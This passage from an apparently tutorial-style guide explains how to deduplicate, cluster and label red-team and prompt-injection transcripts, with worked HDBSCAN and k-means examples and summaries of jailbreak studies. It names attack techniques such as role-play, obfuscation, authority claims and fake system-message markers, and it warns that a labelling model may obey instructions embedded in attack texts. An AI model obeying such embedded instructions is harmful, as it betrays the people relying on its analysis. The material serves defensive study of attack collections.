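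*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports how often an automated attacker finds one, two, three, four or five distinct successes within 30 tries, and averages the five rates. Two successes count as distinct if their similarity is below 0.75. The table shows the results on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, for 159 harmful requests. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite an attack repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves new attacks from jailbreaks written by people.

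| Method | Standard success rate | Average for one to five distinct successes | Average similarity of first five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.79 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.97 |

A method that never finds a second distinct success can score at most 20%, because four of the five rates are zero. AutoDAN's 19.4% therefore means that it nearly always found one attack but almost never a second distinct one, which the standard success rate does not show.

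The comparison between WildTeaming and PAIR is less reliable. The threshold of 0.75 lies between the two methods' average similarities, so many of PAIR's attacks probably fall just short of counting as distinct. A threshold of 0.85 would probably narrow the gap between the two methods considerably, but it would hardly change AutoDAN's score. Results like these are more convincing when a study reports them at several thresholds.

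Repetition also distorts how common each technique appears. In Damianakis and Psounis's corpus, 93% of the templates come from the email competition LLMail-Inject. If the sample they labelled is typical, pooling the competition with the other sources would raise the share of templates with obfuscation from 5% to about 64% and lower the share with role-play, fiction or other invented situations from 14% to 5%. They report the competition separately, which is better than pooling or discarding it because attackers facing a working defence behave differently.

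The remaining 4,663 templates have a smaller version of the same problem. Agent Security Bench contributes 2,000 of them from only five wrappers, and almost none of those 2,000 use social engineering. Counting each of the five wrappers once would raise the share of templates with social engineering from 29.5% to about 52%. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how often people chose social engineering when they wrote a new template.

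### Thresholds for different uses

A single project may therefore need several thresholds. The values in this table apply only to the invented example.

| Use | More costly error | Threshold in the example | How to form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review queue | Hiding a different attack | 0.95 | Greedy selection |
| Statistics | Depends on the question | 0.90, with 0.85 and 0.95 as checks | Complete linkage |
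| Training and test sets | Leaving a copy on both sides | 0.80 or 0.85 | Connected components |

For a review queue, the threshold should be strict because a missed duplicate adds only a few minutes of reading. For statistics, the groups should determine how much weight each transcript gets, and no transcripts need to be deleted. If a conclusion changes between thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, analysts should report the change.

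Splitting a collection into training and test sets needs the loosest threshold. A filter trained on a copy of a test attack will seem better than it is, while a false match only puts two unrelated attacks on the same side of the split. Chaining is mostly harmless here for the same reason, unless one chain includes so much of the collection that no sensible split is possible. Reflection likewise sets a lower Jaccard threshold for pairs that include an evaluation task.

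Even a loose threshold may not stop training data from raising test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues took half of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test, and trained a language model on rewritten versions that kept each puzzle's logic but changed the story. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which had not been used in training. Training on the texts most similar to the mysteries from an ordinary training set had almost no effect. The model had apparently learned how this kind of puzzle works, and removing close pairs would not have prevented that.

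The effect did not appear with another test, ZebraLogic, where training on rewritten logic puzzles gave no improvement on the unpractised half. But attack collections often resemble the MuSR case, with many items from one template, attacker or automated generator. A filter trained on some of these items may do well on the rest without detecting anything new. It is safer to put each template family, and preferably each attacker and source, entirely in either the training set or the test set, and then use the similarity threshold to find copies that are still split between the two.

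## Clustering with density-based methods and their alternatives

Connected components, the grouping rule that suits training and test splits, works poorly for finding types of attack because a chain of a few in-between transcripts can join two unrelated families. DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, lets a chain pass only through items that have enough close neighbours. Density-based methods like this one look for crowded regions separated by sparse ones.

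### DBSCAN

DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours k, which here includes the item itself. It sorts items into three kinds:

- A **core point** has at least k items within the radius.
- A **border point** has fewer, but lies within the radius of a core point.
- **Noise** is everything else.

Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. A border point joins the cluster of a nearby core point, but other points cannot join the cluster through it.

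Seven points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, show how the radius affects the clusters when k = 3. At a radius of 1, the point 1 is a core point because three points lie within the radius (0, 2 and itself), while 0 and 2 are border points. Likewise, 11 is a core point, and 10 and 12 are border points. This gives two clusters of three points and leaves 30 as noise. At a radius of 8, the two clusters merge because the points 2 and 10 are 8 apart. At a radius of 19, the point 30 also joins the merged cluster.

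A single radius fails when families differ in density. Suppose a collection has three families of 20 attacks each. A and B are machine-made variants of two related templates. Attacks in each of these families are 0.05 from their neighbours, and the two families are 0.2 apart. C consists of handwritten attacks, which are 0.3 from their neighbours and at least 0.8 from A and B. Any radius below 0.3 turns C into noise, and any radius of 0.2 or more merges A and B, so no radius finds all three.

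### HDBSCAN step by step

HDBSCAN (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) removes the need to choose a radius. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) describe it as running DBSCAN at every radius and keeping the clusters that persist over many radii. The version of DBSCAN they start from counts border points as noise.

The calculation begins with each item's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A small core distance means a crowded neighbourhood. With the second-nearest other point, the seven points have these values:

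| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 19 |

HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance d between two items with their mutual reachability distance:

mutual reachability(a, b) = max( core(a), core(b), d(a, b) )

Points 2 and 10 stay 8 apart, because 8 exceeds both core distances. Points 12 and 30 are 18 apart, but the core distance of 30 raises the distance to 19. Items in sparse regions therefore end up farther from everything else. According to the documentation of hdbscan, a Python library for the method, this makes it harder for one stray item to bridge two groups.

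The next step is to build the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Seven points need six links. Two links of length 2 join the points in each triple, one of length 8 joins the triples, and one of length 19 connects the point at 30.

The program removes these links from longest to shortest and records what separates. In this example, the minimum cluster size is 3. Removing the link of length 19 separates only the point 30, which is too small to be a cluster, so the program treats it as dropping out of a cluster that continues. Removing the link of length 8 leaves two groups of three, both large enough to be clusters, so this is a real split. Removing the links of length 2 dissolves both groups. The record of real splits is called the condensed tree, and here it has one parent with two children.

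The last step decides whether to keep the parent or the children. It uses λ = 1/distance, which rises as the links get shorter. A cluster appears at some value λ_birth, and each item p leaves it at its own value λₚ, either by dropping out or because the cluster splits. The stability of the cluster is

stability = Σₚ (λₚ − λ_birth)

The parent cluster exists from λ = 0. The point 30 leaves it at λ = 1/19 and the other six points leave at 1/8, so its stability is 0.053 + 6 × 0.125 = 0.80. Each triple appears at 1/8 and dissolves at 1/2, so its stability is 3 × 0.375 = 1.125. The two triples' total of 2.25 exceeds the parent's 0.80, so the program keeps the triples and labels the point 30, which belongs to neither, as noise.

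The same rule finds all three attack families from the earlier example. A and B each have a stability of 300, against 150 for the cluster that merges them, so they stay separate. C has a stability of only 42, but it is kept because its part of the tree contains no alternative cluster.

The library also gives every clustered item a membership strength between 0 and 1, based on how long it stayed in the cluster. Reviewers can read the strongest members first to see what a cluster is about, and then the weakest to see where it ends.

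### The three settings

**Minimum cluster size** is the smallest group that counts as a cluster. The hdbscan documentation recommends setting it to the smallest group the user would consider a cluster. This is sound advice, but a small change in the setting can change the results abruptly. If the minimum in the example is 4 instead of 3, the split at distance 8 produces two groups that are too small to count as clusters. No real split remains, and because the library does not by default accept the whole collection as one cluster, all seven points become noise.

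Small families of attacks are affected just as severely. With a minimum of 15, two of the five groups of widely transferable attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found could not form their own clusters.

**Minimum samples** is the number of neighbours used to determine the core distance. Higher values smooth the density estimate and produce more noise. In the example, each point has only two close neighbours. Using the third-nearest point raises the core distances in the triples from 1–2 to 8–10, so the triples no longer stand out and everything again becomes noise. A family therefore needs more members than the minimum samples setting to count as dense.

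Users often change both settings without meaning to, because minimum samples takes the value of minimum cluster size unless they set it separately. In one example in the hdbscan documentation, raising the minimum cluster size to 60 leaves only two clusters. Some of the lost clusters had more than 60 members, but the higher minimum samples value had turned them into noise. In *hdbscan*, a version for R, a single setting controls both values. A team that wants small clusters without much noise should lower both values, and one that wants to ignore small clusters without creating more noise should raise only the minimum cluster size.

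**Selection epsilon** prevents splits below a chosen distance. In the example with three families, A and B separate at 0.2, so an epsilon of 0.25 would keep them in one cluster and leave C unchanged. The setting is useful when HDBSCAN breaks a dense family into many fragments. attpc's *Clustering Configuration*, a manual for nuclear-physics software, warns that the value must match the scale of the distances the program receives.

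### Fourteen clusters or twenty-four

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* sets both minimum cluster size and minimum samples to 15, and selection epsilon to 0.25. The 14 clusters of harmful requests mentioned earlier come from a run in which the automated attacker explored widely. It made 1,552 successful attacks on Llama-3-70B using 1,321 different requests. The largest cluster, on mental health, holds 24% of them.

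In another run, the attacker concentrated on what had already worked. It succeeded 4,500 times, and HDBSCAN found 24 clusters of requests. The researchers attribute the finer division to the larger number of successes. But the number of different requests fell to 1,052, so each successful request occurred about four times on average, compared with 1.2 times in the first run. If the clustering included the repeats, a request that succeeded 16 times would have 15 neighbours at distance 0 and could form a cluster by itself. Some of the ten extra clusters may therefore reflect repetition rather than new topics.

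Copies affect HDBSCAN more than most methods because λ is one divided by the distance, which grows without limit as the distance shrinks. A handful of near-identical messages can therefore outweigh a large, varied family. Removing duplicates solves this, but a template with 40 close variants, reduced to one representative, may then become noise even though it was the most popular in the collection. After greedy selection at a cosine similarity of 0.90, no two remaining embeddings of length 1 can be closer than √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45, which thins out the densest regions. A reasonable compromise is to remove only exact and almost exact copies before clustering and keep the looser variants that make a template family visible.

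A team should publish its distance measure along with its settings, because the effect of the epsilon of 0.25 depends on the measure. With Euclidean distance between embeddings of length 1, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.97 and would merge little except near-copies. With cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, it corresponds to a similarity of 0.75 and could merge whole subtopics.

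The share of tactics labelled as noise is equally important. The four largest families in the first run hold 89% of the tactics. If that means 89% of all successful tactics, noise can be at most 11%. If it means 89% of only the clustered tactics, the noise share could be any size, and the nine families might describe only a minority of the successful tactics.

### Why many dimensions weaken density

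Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where distances between random points vary much less than in two dimensions. Suppose 5,000 embeddings of length 1 point in random directions. In two dimensions, a typical item's 15th-nearest neighbour is about 0.009 away, and the median distance to the other items is 1.41. In 768 dimensions, the median is still about 1.41, but the 15th-nearest neighbour is 1.34 away, only 5% closer than the median.

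Core distances in such data are nearly all the same, so they barely distinguish dense regions from sparse ones. The values of λ also fall in a narrow range, and small random variations in the data can determine which clusters look stable.

Real embeddings are less extreme, because texts on related subjects vary mainly in far fewer directions. Variants of one template still lie very close together, and HDBSCAN can find them. Attacks that share a technique but little wording are harder to find, because they may be only slightly closer to one another than to everything else, a difference too small for a density estimate based on 15 neighbours to detect reliably.

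The calculation is also slower in high dimensions. The fast versions of HDBSCAN use search trees to find neighbours without comparing every pair of points, but the trees work well only in low dimensions.

### What UMAP does before clustering

The usual remedy for both problems is to reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions first. UMAP starts by finding each item's nearest neighbours, often 10 or 15. It gives the link from item a to its neighbour b a weight of

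w(a→b) = exp( −(d(a, b) − ρₐ) / σₐ )

where ρₐ is the distance from a to its nearest neighbour and σₐ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each item. If both items list each other as neighbours, UMAP combines the two weights as w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂. It then places all the items in a space with fewer dimensions and moves them step by step, pulling linked items together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

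UMAP gives each item its own scale, which evens out the differences in density that HDBSCAN relies on. Suppose UMAP processes the seven points with two neighbours per point. The nearest neighbour of 30 is 12, at a distance of 18. Subtracting ρ leaves 0, so the link gets a weight of 1, the same as the link between 0 and 1. UMAP would tend to place 30 beside the second triple, and HDBSCAN might no longer recognise it as noise, which is a serious disadvantage for a team looking for unusual attacks.

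UMAP can also create false groups or split real ones. With two neighbours per point, no link joins the two triples, so the distance between them on the map is meaningless. With three, points 2 and 10 are linked, and UMAP draws the triples together. In a collection without real groups, UMAP pulls together items that happen to be near one another, and the map may show clumps. A family that changes gradually can split where it has few links. Because the starting positions are partly random, another run may divide the items differently.

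Any group found this way therefore needs checking in the original embeddings. If two clusters look far apart on the map but the average cosine similarity between them is almost as high as within them, the gap probably comes from UMAP. It is also worth repeating the process with different random seeds and neighbour counts, as part of the stability tests described later.

Published maps can also look more convincing than the underlying data when researchers use labels to choose the map. Damianakis and Psounis tried four ways of reducing their embeddings to two dimensions and kept the one whose map best matched their technique labels. The chosen method reduced the embeddings to the 50 directions in which they varied most, then applied UMAP with 15 neighbours. This is a sensible way to draw an informative map, but the map's agreement with the labels is not an independent test. They avoided this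 problem when comparing encoders by using the full embeddings.

Two dimensions are useful for display, but clustering can use more. *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, for example, used UMAP to reduce embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 before its automated attacker learned from them. Ten dimensions worked better than 50, although the goal was to predict successful attacks, not to cluster them.

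### HDBSCAN on prompt-injection templates

Damianakis and Psounis also ran HDBSCAN on the full embeddings (4,096 or 5,120 dimensions) of their 4,663 templates. The results were poor with all three encoder settings. The table compares HDBSCAN with k-means and Ward's agglomerative method by adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the technique labels.

| Encoder setting | HDBSCAN clusters | Noise | AMI, HDBSCAN | AMI, k-means | AMI, Ward |
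|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM, no instruction | 4 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| F2LLM, with instruction | 2 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 16 | 81% | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

A low noise share does not mean the clustering succeeded. With the instruction, HDBSCAN placed 93% of the templates in only two clusters, too few to separate 33 techniques. With Qwen, about 890 templates were left in 16 clusters, which agreed with the labels no better than chance.

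The comparison is somewhat unfair to HDBSCAN. K-means and Ward's method were set to produce 33 clusters, the number of techniques, which a team with unlabelled attacks would not know. HDBSCAN had to determine the number from the data. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that scores are strictly comparable only between methods that produce the same number of clusters and treat noise the same way. They also ran HDBSCAN without first reducing the dimensions of the embeddings. The experiment is good evidence against using HDBSCAN directly on high-dimensional embeddings to find techniques, but it doesn't show how the method would perform after UMAP.

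HDBSCAN's clusters were also better separated than those of k-means. The silhouette score compares an item's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means clear separation, and a value near 0 means the item lies between clusters. HDBSCAN averaged 0.32 to 0.40 over only the templates it kept, while k-means averaged 0.09 to 0.12 over all templates. Even the k-means clusters that best matched the labels were therefore barely separated.

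McInnes and Healy distinguish clustering, which finds groups that exist in the data, from partitioning, which divides up all the data whether groups exist or not. They want a method to fail informatively when there are no clear clusters. A noise share of 81% is an informative failure of this kind, whereas k-means returns 33 clusters from any collection of at least 33 different items. Yet the partition was more useful here, because the embeddings contained information about technique that did not form dense, separate groups.

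### K-means

K-means starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between items and their centres. The method works best when groups are roughly round and similar in spread. Every item goes into a cluster, however far it is from the centre.

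On the seven points with k = 2, the best solution puts 30 in its own cluster and merges the other six, for a sum of 154. Separating the two triples and adding 30 to the second would give 275. With k = 3, k-means puts the two triples and 30 in separate clusters. Outliers have less influence when embeddings have length 1, because no two can be more than 2 apart. An unusual attack is then more likely to be assigned to a large cluster than to get its own centre.

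K-means can also miss small families when large ones are present, because it minimises the total squared distance between attacks and their nearest centres. Suppose a family of 2,000 attacks has an average squared distance of 0.5 from its centre, and splitting it in two would reduce this average by 5%. The split would lower the total by 50. Giving 20 unusual attacks their own centre, if each is at a squared distance of 1 from the nearest existing centre, could lower it by at most 20. Splitting the large family would therefore produce the lower total, even if the division meant nothing to a reviewer.

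The great advantage of k-means is that it requires little computation. With 100 centres, one pass over the 271,588 attempts in the competition takes about 27 million distance calculations, less than a thousandth of the number needed to compare every pair.

### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with each item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The result is a tree that reviewers can cut at any level, for example to see broad families first and then their variants. What counts as close depends on the linkage rule:

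- **Single linkage** uses the closest pair of items and is prone to chaining. HDBSCAN applies this rule to mutual reachability distances.
- **Complete linkage** uses the most distant pair and favours compact clusters.
- **Average linkage** uses the mean distance over all pairs.
- **Ward's method** chooses the merger that increases the sum of squared distances least, so it shares the preferences of k-means.

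The basic method assigns every item to a group, but a team can stop merging at a maximum distance and set aside the clusters that are still small. To find topics on which a model gives harmful answers, Kour and colleagues stopped merging at an average cosine distance of 0.2 and treated clusters of fewer than ten questions as outliers. They also blocked any merger that would mix questions with very different harmfulness scores.

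They compared this with three uses of HDBSCAN, each of which has a weakness. Clustering all the questions and then selecting the harmful clusters can miss a small vulnerable region inside a large cluster. Clustering only the successful attacks can make a region look vulnerable even when most attempts there failed, because the failures are no longer in the data. Adding a penalty for failed attacks to the distance between questions sometimes produced no clusters.

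The agglomerative method's clusters matched the predefined harm categories best for four of the five models tested. With Llama 2, for instance, its adjusted Rand index was 0.24, compared with 0.04 to 0.18 for the HDBSCAN versions. The comparison covers only the five most harmful clusters from each method, and the agglomerative method was designed for this task. Still, the comparison shows that a method doesn't have to be density-based to leave items ungrouped. The warning about discarding failures applies to any clustering of attack data. A team that wants to know where a model is weak should cluster all the attempts and then compare success rates between clusters.

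Memory is the main obstacle. Storing the distances between all pairs of 10,000 transcripts takes about 200 megabytes at four bytes per distance. Storing them for the competition's 271,588 tries would take almost 150 gigabytes.

### Graph communities

A graph method treats each transcript as a node and links the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Instead of merging whole chains, community detection looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. The usual measure is modularity:

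Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − (D_c/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number inside community c, and D_c is the total number of link ends attached to its members. The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes to neighbouring communities when this raises Q. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

Suppose six transcripts form two triangles, and one extra link joins the triangles. There are seven links in total, and each triangle has three internal links and seven link ends. Keeping the triangles separate gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36, while merging them gives 0. Louvain therefore keeps them separate, whereas connected components would wrongly merge them because of the one link between them.

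However, the outcome depends on the rest of the collection. If the two triangles belong to a larger graph, merging them changes Q by 1/m − 49/(2m²), which is positive once the graph has at least 25 links. Adding unrelated transcripts can therefore cause two small families to merge, even if only one link joins them. In a large collection, a team should rerun the algorithm inside each big community to look for smaller ones.

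Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Do Anything Now*, an early study of jailbreaks shared online. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They measured similarity by edit distance and linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, which kept 0.457% of possible links, or about 4,500. Louvain divided the prompts into 131 communities, 90.84% of which had fewer than nine prompts.

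The small communities appeared on two sources on average and came from two accounts over 42 days. The larger ones spread across seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share effective prompts more and make more variants of them. That is plausible, but a community with more members will tend to cover more accounts and a longer period whether or not its prompts work well.

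The comparison used wording, so these communities are families of templates, not techniques. Embeddings might have been less useful. When Shen and colleagues mapped embeddings of the jailbreaks together with ordinary prompts, most jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests for role-play.

The number of communities hardly depended on the algorithm. Three other methods found 127, 130 and 140. Shen and colleagues chose Louvain because it had the highest modularity, which is a weak reason, since Louvain is designed to maximise modularity. The similarity threshold probably matters more. They chose it from the distribution of similarity scores, and checking it against labelled pairs would have made the count more convincing.

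HDBSCAN can miss communities this small. A minimum cluster size of nine would have kept about 119 of the 131 communities from appearing as clusters. In collections like this one, most distinct attacks belong to small families, so a setting that produces a tidy list of clusters will leave most of those families out.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | Forces every item into a group | Cost for n items |
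|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Clusters have similar density | No | Up to n² comparisons |
| HDBSCAN | Clusters are denser than their surroundings | No | Up to n² comparisons, fewer in low dimensions |
| K-means | Groups are round and similar in spread, and k is known | Yes | n × k comparisons per pass |
| Agglomerative | The linkage rule reflects what makes attacks similar | Yes, unless merging stops early | About n² comparisons and n² memory |
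| Graph communities | Links above the threshold are meaningful | Items without links stay alone | Up to n² comparisons to find links, then fast |

HDBSCAN is the better choice for a first look at an unfamiliar collection that mixes large template families with many one-off attacks. It doesn't require the number of families in advance, and the share of transcripts it labels as noise indicates how much of the collection the clusters describe. DBSCAN makes sense when a team has already calibrated a distance threshold on labelled pairs and wants to apply the same threshold everywhere.

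K-means suits tasks in which every transcript needs a group, such as drawing a balanced sample for reviewers or comparing success rates across the whole collection. Judging by the prompt-injection templates, it is also the better starting point for grouping transcripts by technique, provided that the encoder represents techniques. A team that doesn't know how many techniques to expect can set k too high and have a person merge clusters that look alike, since merging two clusters is easier than noticing that one cluster contains two techniques.

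For a few thousand transcripts, agglomerative clustering gives reviewers a tree in which they can move between broad and narrow groups without rerunning the clustering. Graph community detection is convenient after duplicate detection, which has already found the similar pairs. It is particularly useful for tracing how a template spread and changed, because each link joins two transcripts that a reviewer can open and compare.

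The methods can also be used in sequence. In a collection of several hundred thousand transcripts, k-means can first divide the embeddings into a few hundred coarse groups, and HDBSCAN or agglomerative clustering can cluster each group into families. This avoids most of the pairwise comparisons, but it splits any family that crosses a boundary between coarse groups. Comparing the centres of the final clusters across groups will find many of the split families with little extra computation.

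## Naming clusters with topic-modelling tools and language models

A clustering algorithm gives each transcript only a cluster number, so the clusters still need names. Reviewers will often decide from the name alone whether to open a cluster. Topic-modelling tools build names from the words that distinguish a cluster's texts from the rest. Language models can instead read some of the texts and describe what they have in common.

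### BERTopic

BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, is a widely used topic-modelling tool. Its first steps are familiar: an encoder embeds the texts, UMAP reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions, and HDBSCAN finds the clusters. BERTopic then joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and scores every word t in every cluster c:

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) · log(1 + A / f(t))

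Here tf(t, c) is the number of times word t occurs in cluster c, f(t) is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere, and the highest-scoring words become the cluster's name. Grootendorst calls this class-based TF-IDF because it applies an old formula for scoring words in single documents to whole clusters, or classes.

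Suppose a collection has 38 clusters of 1,000 words each, and one of them is about fraud.

| Word | Uses in the fraud cluster | Uses in all clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 20 | 20 | 78.6 |
| the | 60 | 2,280 | 21.8 |
| pretend | 20 | 760 | 16.8 |

"Pretend" is as common in the fraud cluster as "invoice", but it scores only about a fifth as high because attackers use role-play for every topic. "The" still scores higher than "pretend", so BERTopic users usually remove very common words first.

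Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and Top2Vec are two alternatives to BERTopic. LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003, uses no embeddings. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and it estimates both from which words occur together. An attack can therefore belong partly to one topic and partly to another, but the user has to choose the number of topics, and short texts contain few co-occurring words for LDA to learn from. Top2Vec, which Dimo Angelov published in 2020, clusters embeddings much as BERTopic does. It names a cluster after the words whose embeddings lie closest to the cluster's centre, even if those words are rare in its texts. BERTopic's names are easier to check, because a reviewer can search for the words and find the transcripts that contain them.

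### BERTopic on red-team transcripts

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, ran BERTopic on all 38,961 transcripts that Ganguli and colleagues had released. They wanted to know whether a model trained to score harmlessness treats some kinds of risk as less serious than others. This required a harm topic for each attack, but people had tagged only 742 of the transcripts. BERTopic grouped 27,596 transcripts into 38 topics and left the other 11,365, or 29%, as outliers.

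The topics came with keywords such as "drugs, drug, cocaine" rather than category names, so the researchers matched each topic by hand to a tag from the original dataset, such as making and smuggling drugs. They then matched each tag to one of five broad risks from a published list. They checked the result against the human tags with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement was high for malicious uses, for discrimination and hateful content, and for information hazards, such as leaks of private data. It was poor for misinformation and for harms that arise from the conversation itself, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so the researchers dropped both categories.

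They suggest that either the human taggers or the algorithm may have been imprecise. Another possibility is that misinformation has no vocabulary of its own. A false claim about a vaccine uses much the same words as a true one, so an algorithm that groups texts by subject would put both under vaccines.

After these losses, 24,017 transcripts remained, or 62% of the collection. Harandizadeh and colleagues count 22.5% of the outliers as successful attacks, compared with 23.1% of the transcripts that received a topic. A reviewer who read only the 38 topics would have missed 2,557 successful attacks.

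### Why keywords favour harm topics

Techniques, unlike harm topics, usually don't have their own nouns. If the clusters follow harm topics, technique words such as "pretend" are spread across all of them and score low everywhere. Clustering by technique solves only part of the problem. If a cluster contains 100 attacks that claim authority, and the attackers pose as doctors, police officers, system administrators and 17 other roles, each role appears in about five attacks, which is too few for any of these words to describe the cluster.

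Some techniques also depend on a message's format. For example, an attacker may imitate the markers that separate a system message from a user's message, but BERTopic ignores punctuation by default when it counts words.

Template families are the exception, because copies of one template share unusual phrases that make their keywords distinctive. These keywords identify the template but don't show how it works, so a reviewer still has to read an example. Keywords are therefore most useful next to a written label. Because they come directly from word counts, a reviewer can use them to spot a label that a language model has made up.

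### How Clio names clusters

A language model can recognise that a supposed doctor and a supposed police officer are both claiming authority, even if their messages share no important words. The best-known system that uses language models this way is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic designed so that its staff don't have to read users' conversations. Many later systems have copied the design, although Tamkin and colleagues point to earlier tools that embed, cluster and summarise text.

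Clio has a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answer a question about each conversation in at most two sentences, usually about what the user wants from the assistant. A question about the user's prompting style would produce different clusters. An encoder embeds the answers, and k-means sorts them into up to several thousand clusters. The researchers found that k-means works surprisingly well because types of conversation blend into one another. They keep the exact number of clusters secret because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

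A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It receives the summaries of 50 randomly chosen members and of the 50 non-members closest to the cluster's centre. It must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that both fit most of the members and distinguish them from the non-members. It must also be specific, assume neither good nor bad faith, and not avoid harmful subjects. The last requirement is essential for attack data because a model trained to be careful may otherwise refuse or choose a euphemism.

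The non-members are included to prevent names that are accurate but too broad. Suppose one cluster contains requests for scam emails that imitate banks, while its neighbours contain requests for scam emails that imitate employers and delivery companies. A model given only the first cluster might name it "Write scam emails", which fits all three. If the model is also given examples from the neighbours, it is more likely to mention banks in the name.

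### Building the hierarchy

Several thousand names are too many to read, so Clio groups the clusters into broader categories, and those into broader ones still. The names may not all fit into one prompt, so Clio first uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, from a prompt that again includes the nearest clusters outside it. The model then removes duplicate proposals, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio shuffles the list of categories for the assignment step because models can favour options by their position.

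The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor at each level. For L levels,

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in total, each level is (10/1000)^(1/2) = 0.1 times the size of the one below it, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering for this step, but found the results worse. A disadvantage of their method for research is that a language model may build a different tree on the next run, whereas an agglomerative tree is determined by the distances between clusters.

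Naming clusters costs much less than summarising conversations. At 2024 prices, the researchers estimate a total of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each: $45.00 for the summaries, $3.75 for naming 1,000 clusters and $0.06 for the hierarchy. A team can therefore afford to name every cluster several times from different samples. If the names conflict, the cluster is probably mixed.

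### How well Clio performed

To test the whole process, the researchers generated conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, and Claude produced narrower subjects within each category, then user requests, and finally 19,476 full conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It placed 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

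On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories, the accuracy was 84%, which is the more relevant figure for attack transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the generated conversations.

Both figures make the task look easier than it is, because Clio received the correct list of top-level categories, which a team with an unfamiliar collection would not have. When Clio had to invent its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The generated conversations were also tidier than real ones, since each was about a single subject.

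The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the inaccurate ones usually left out some requests from a long conversation. In 183 clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong, though these misplacements were often subtle. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of the clusters of conversations that safety filters had flagged. Most of the bad titles in the flagged set were too vague about the type of harm, which a reviewer of attacks needs to know.

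Clio has also found real abuse. In one cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Investigators concluded the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say simple text matching would have missed several of the cases they found.

### Which members to show the model

A cluster's name can only describe the transcripts given to the model, so the sample matters. The table gives the chance that a random sample from a large cluster entirely misses a smaller group of attacks that work differently from the rest.

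| Smaller group's share of the cluster | 5 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | Under 0.01% |

Choosing the members closest to the centre instead shows the typical attack clearly, but is usually worse at revealing a minority, which tends to lie further out. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, recommends looking at several kinds of sample before naming a cluster. Taxi is the security company Rival's system for analysing AI agent logs. In its more careful mode, an AI agent reads members from the centre of a cluster, members from its edge and a varied selection, along with the cluster's distinctive words. If the members at the edge seem to involve a different activity from those at the centre, the agent splits the cluster before naming it.

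Dar also has the agent review all the names together to make them equally specific and clearly different. Taxi's simpler mode names each cluster separately, which can give two clusters almost the same name.

The sample of transcripts used to name a cluster should be drawn after duplicates are removed and include only a few from each attacker. Otherwise, one person's favourite template can determine the name of a varied cluster. Where possible, the naming model should work from descriptions of the attacks, because it may follow instructions in the raw messages instead of naming the cluster.

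### From 150,000 tags to 27 strategies

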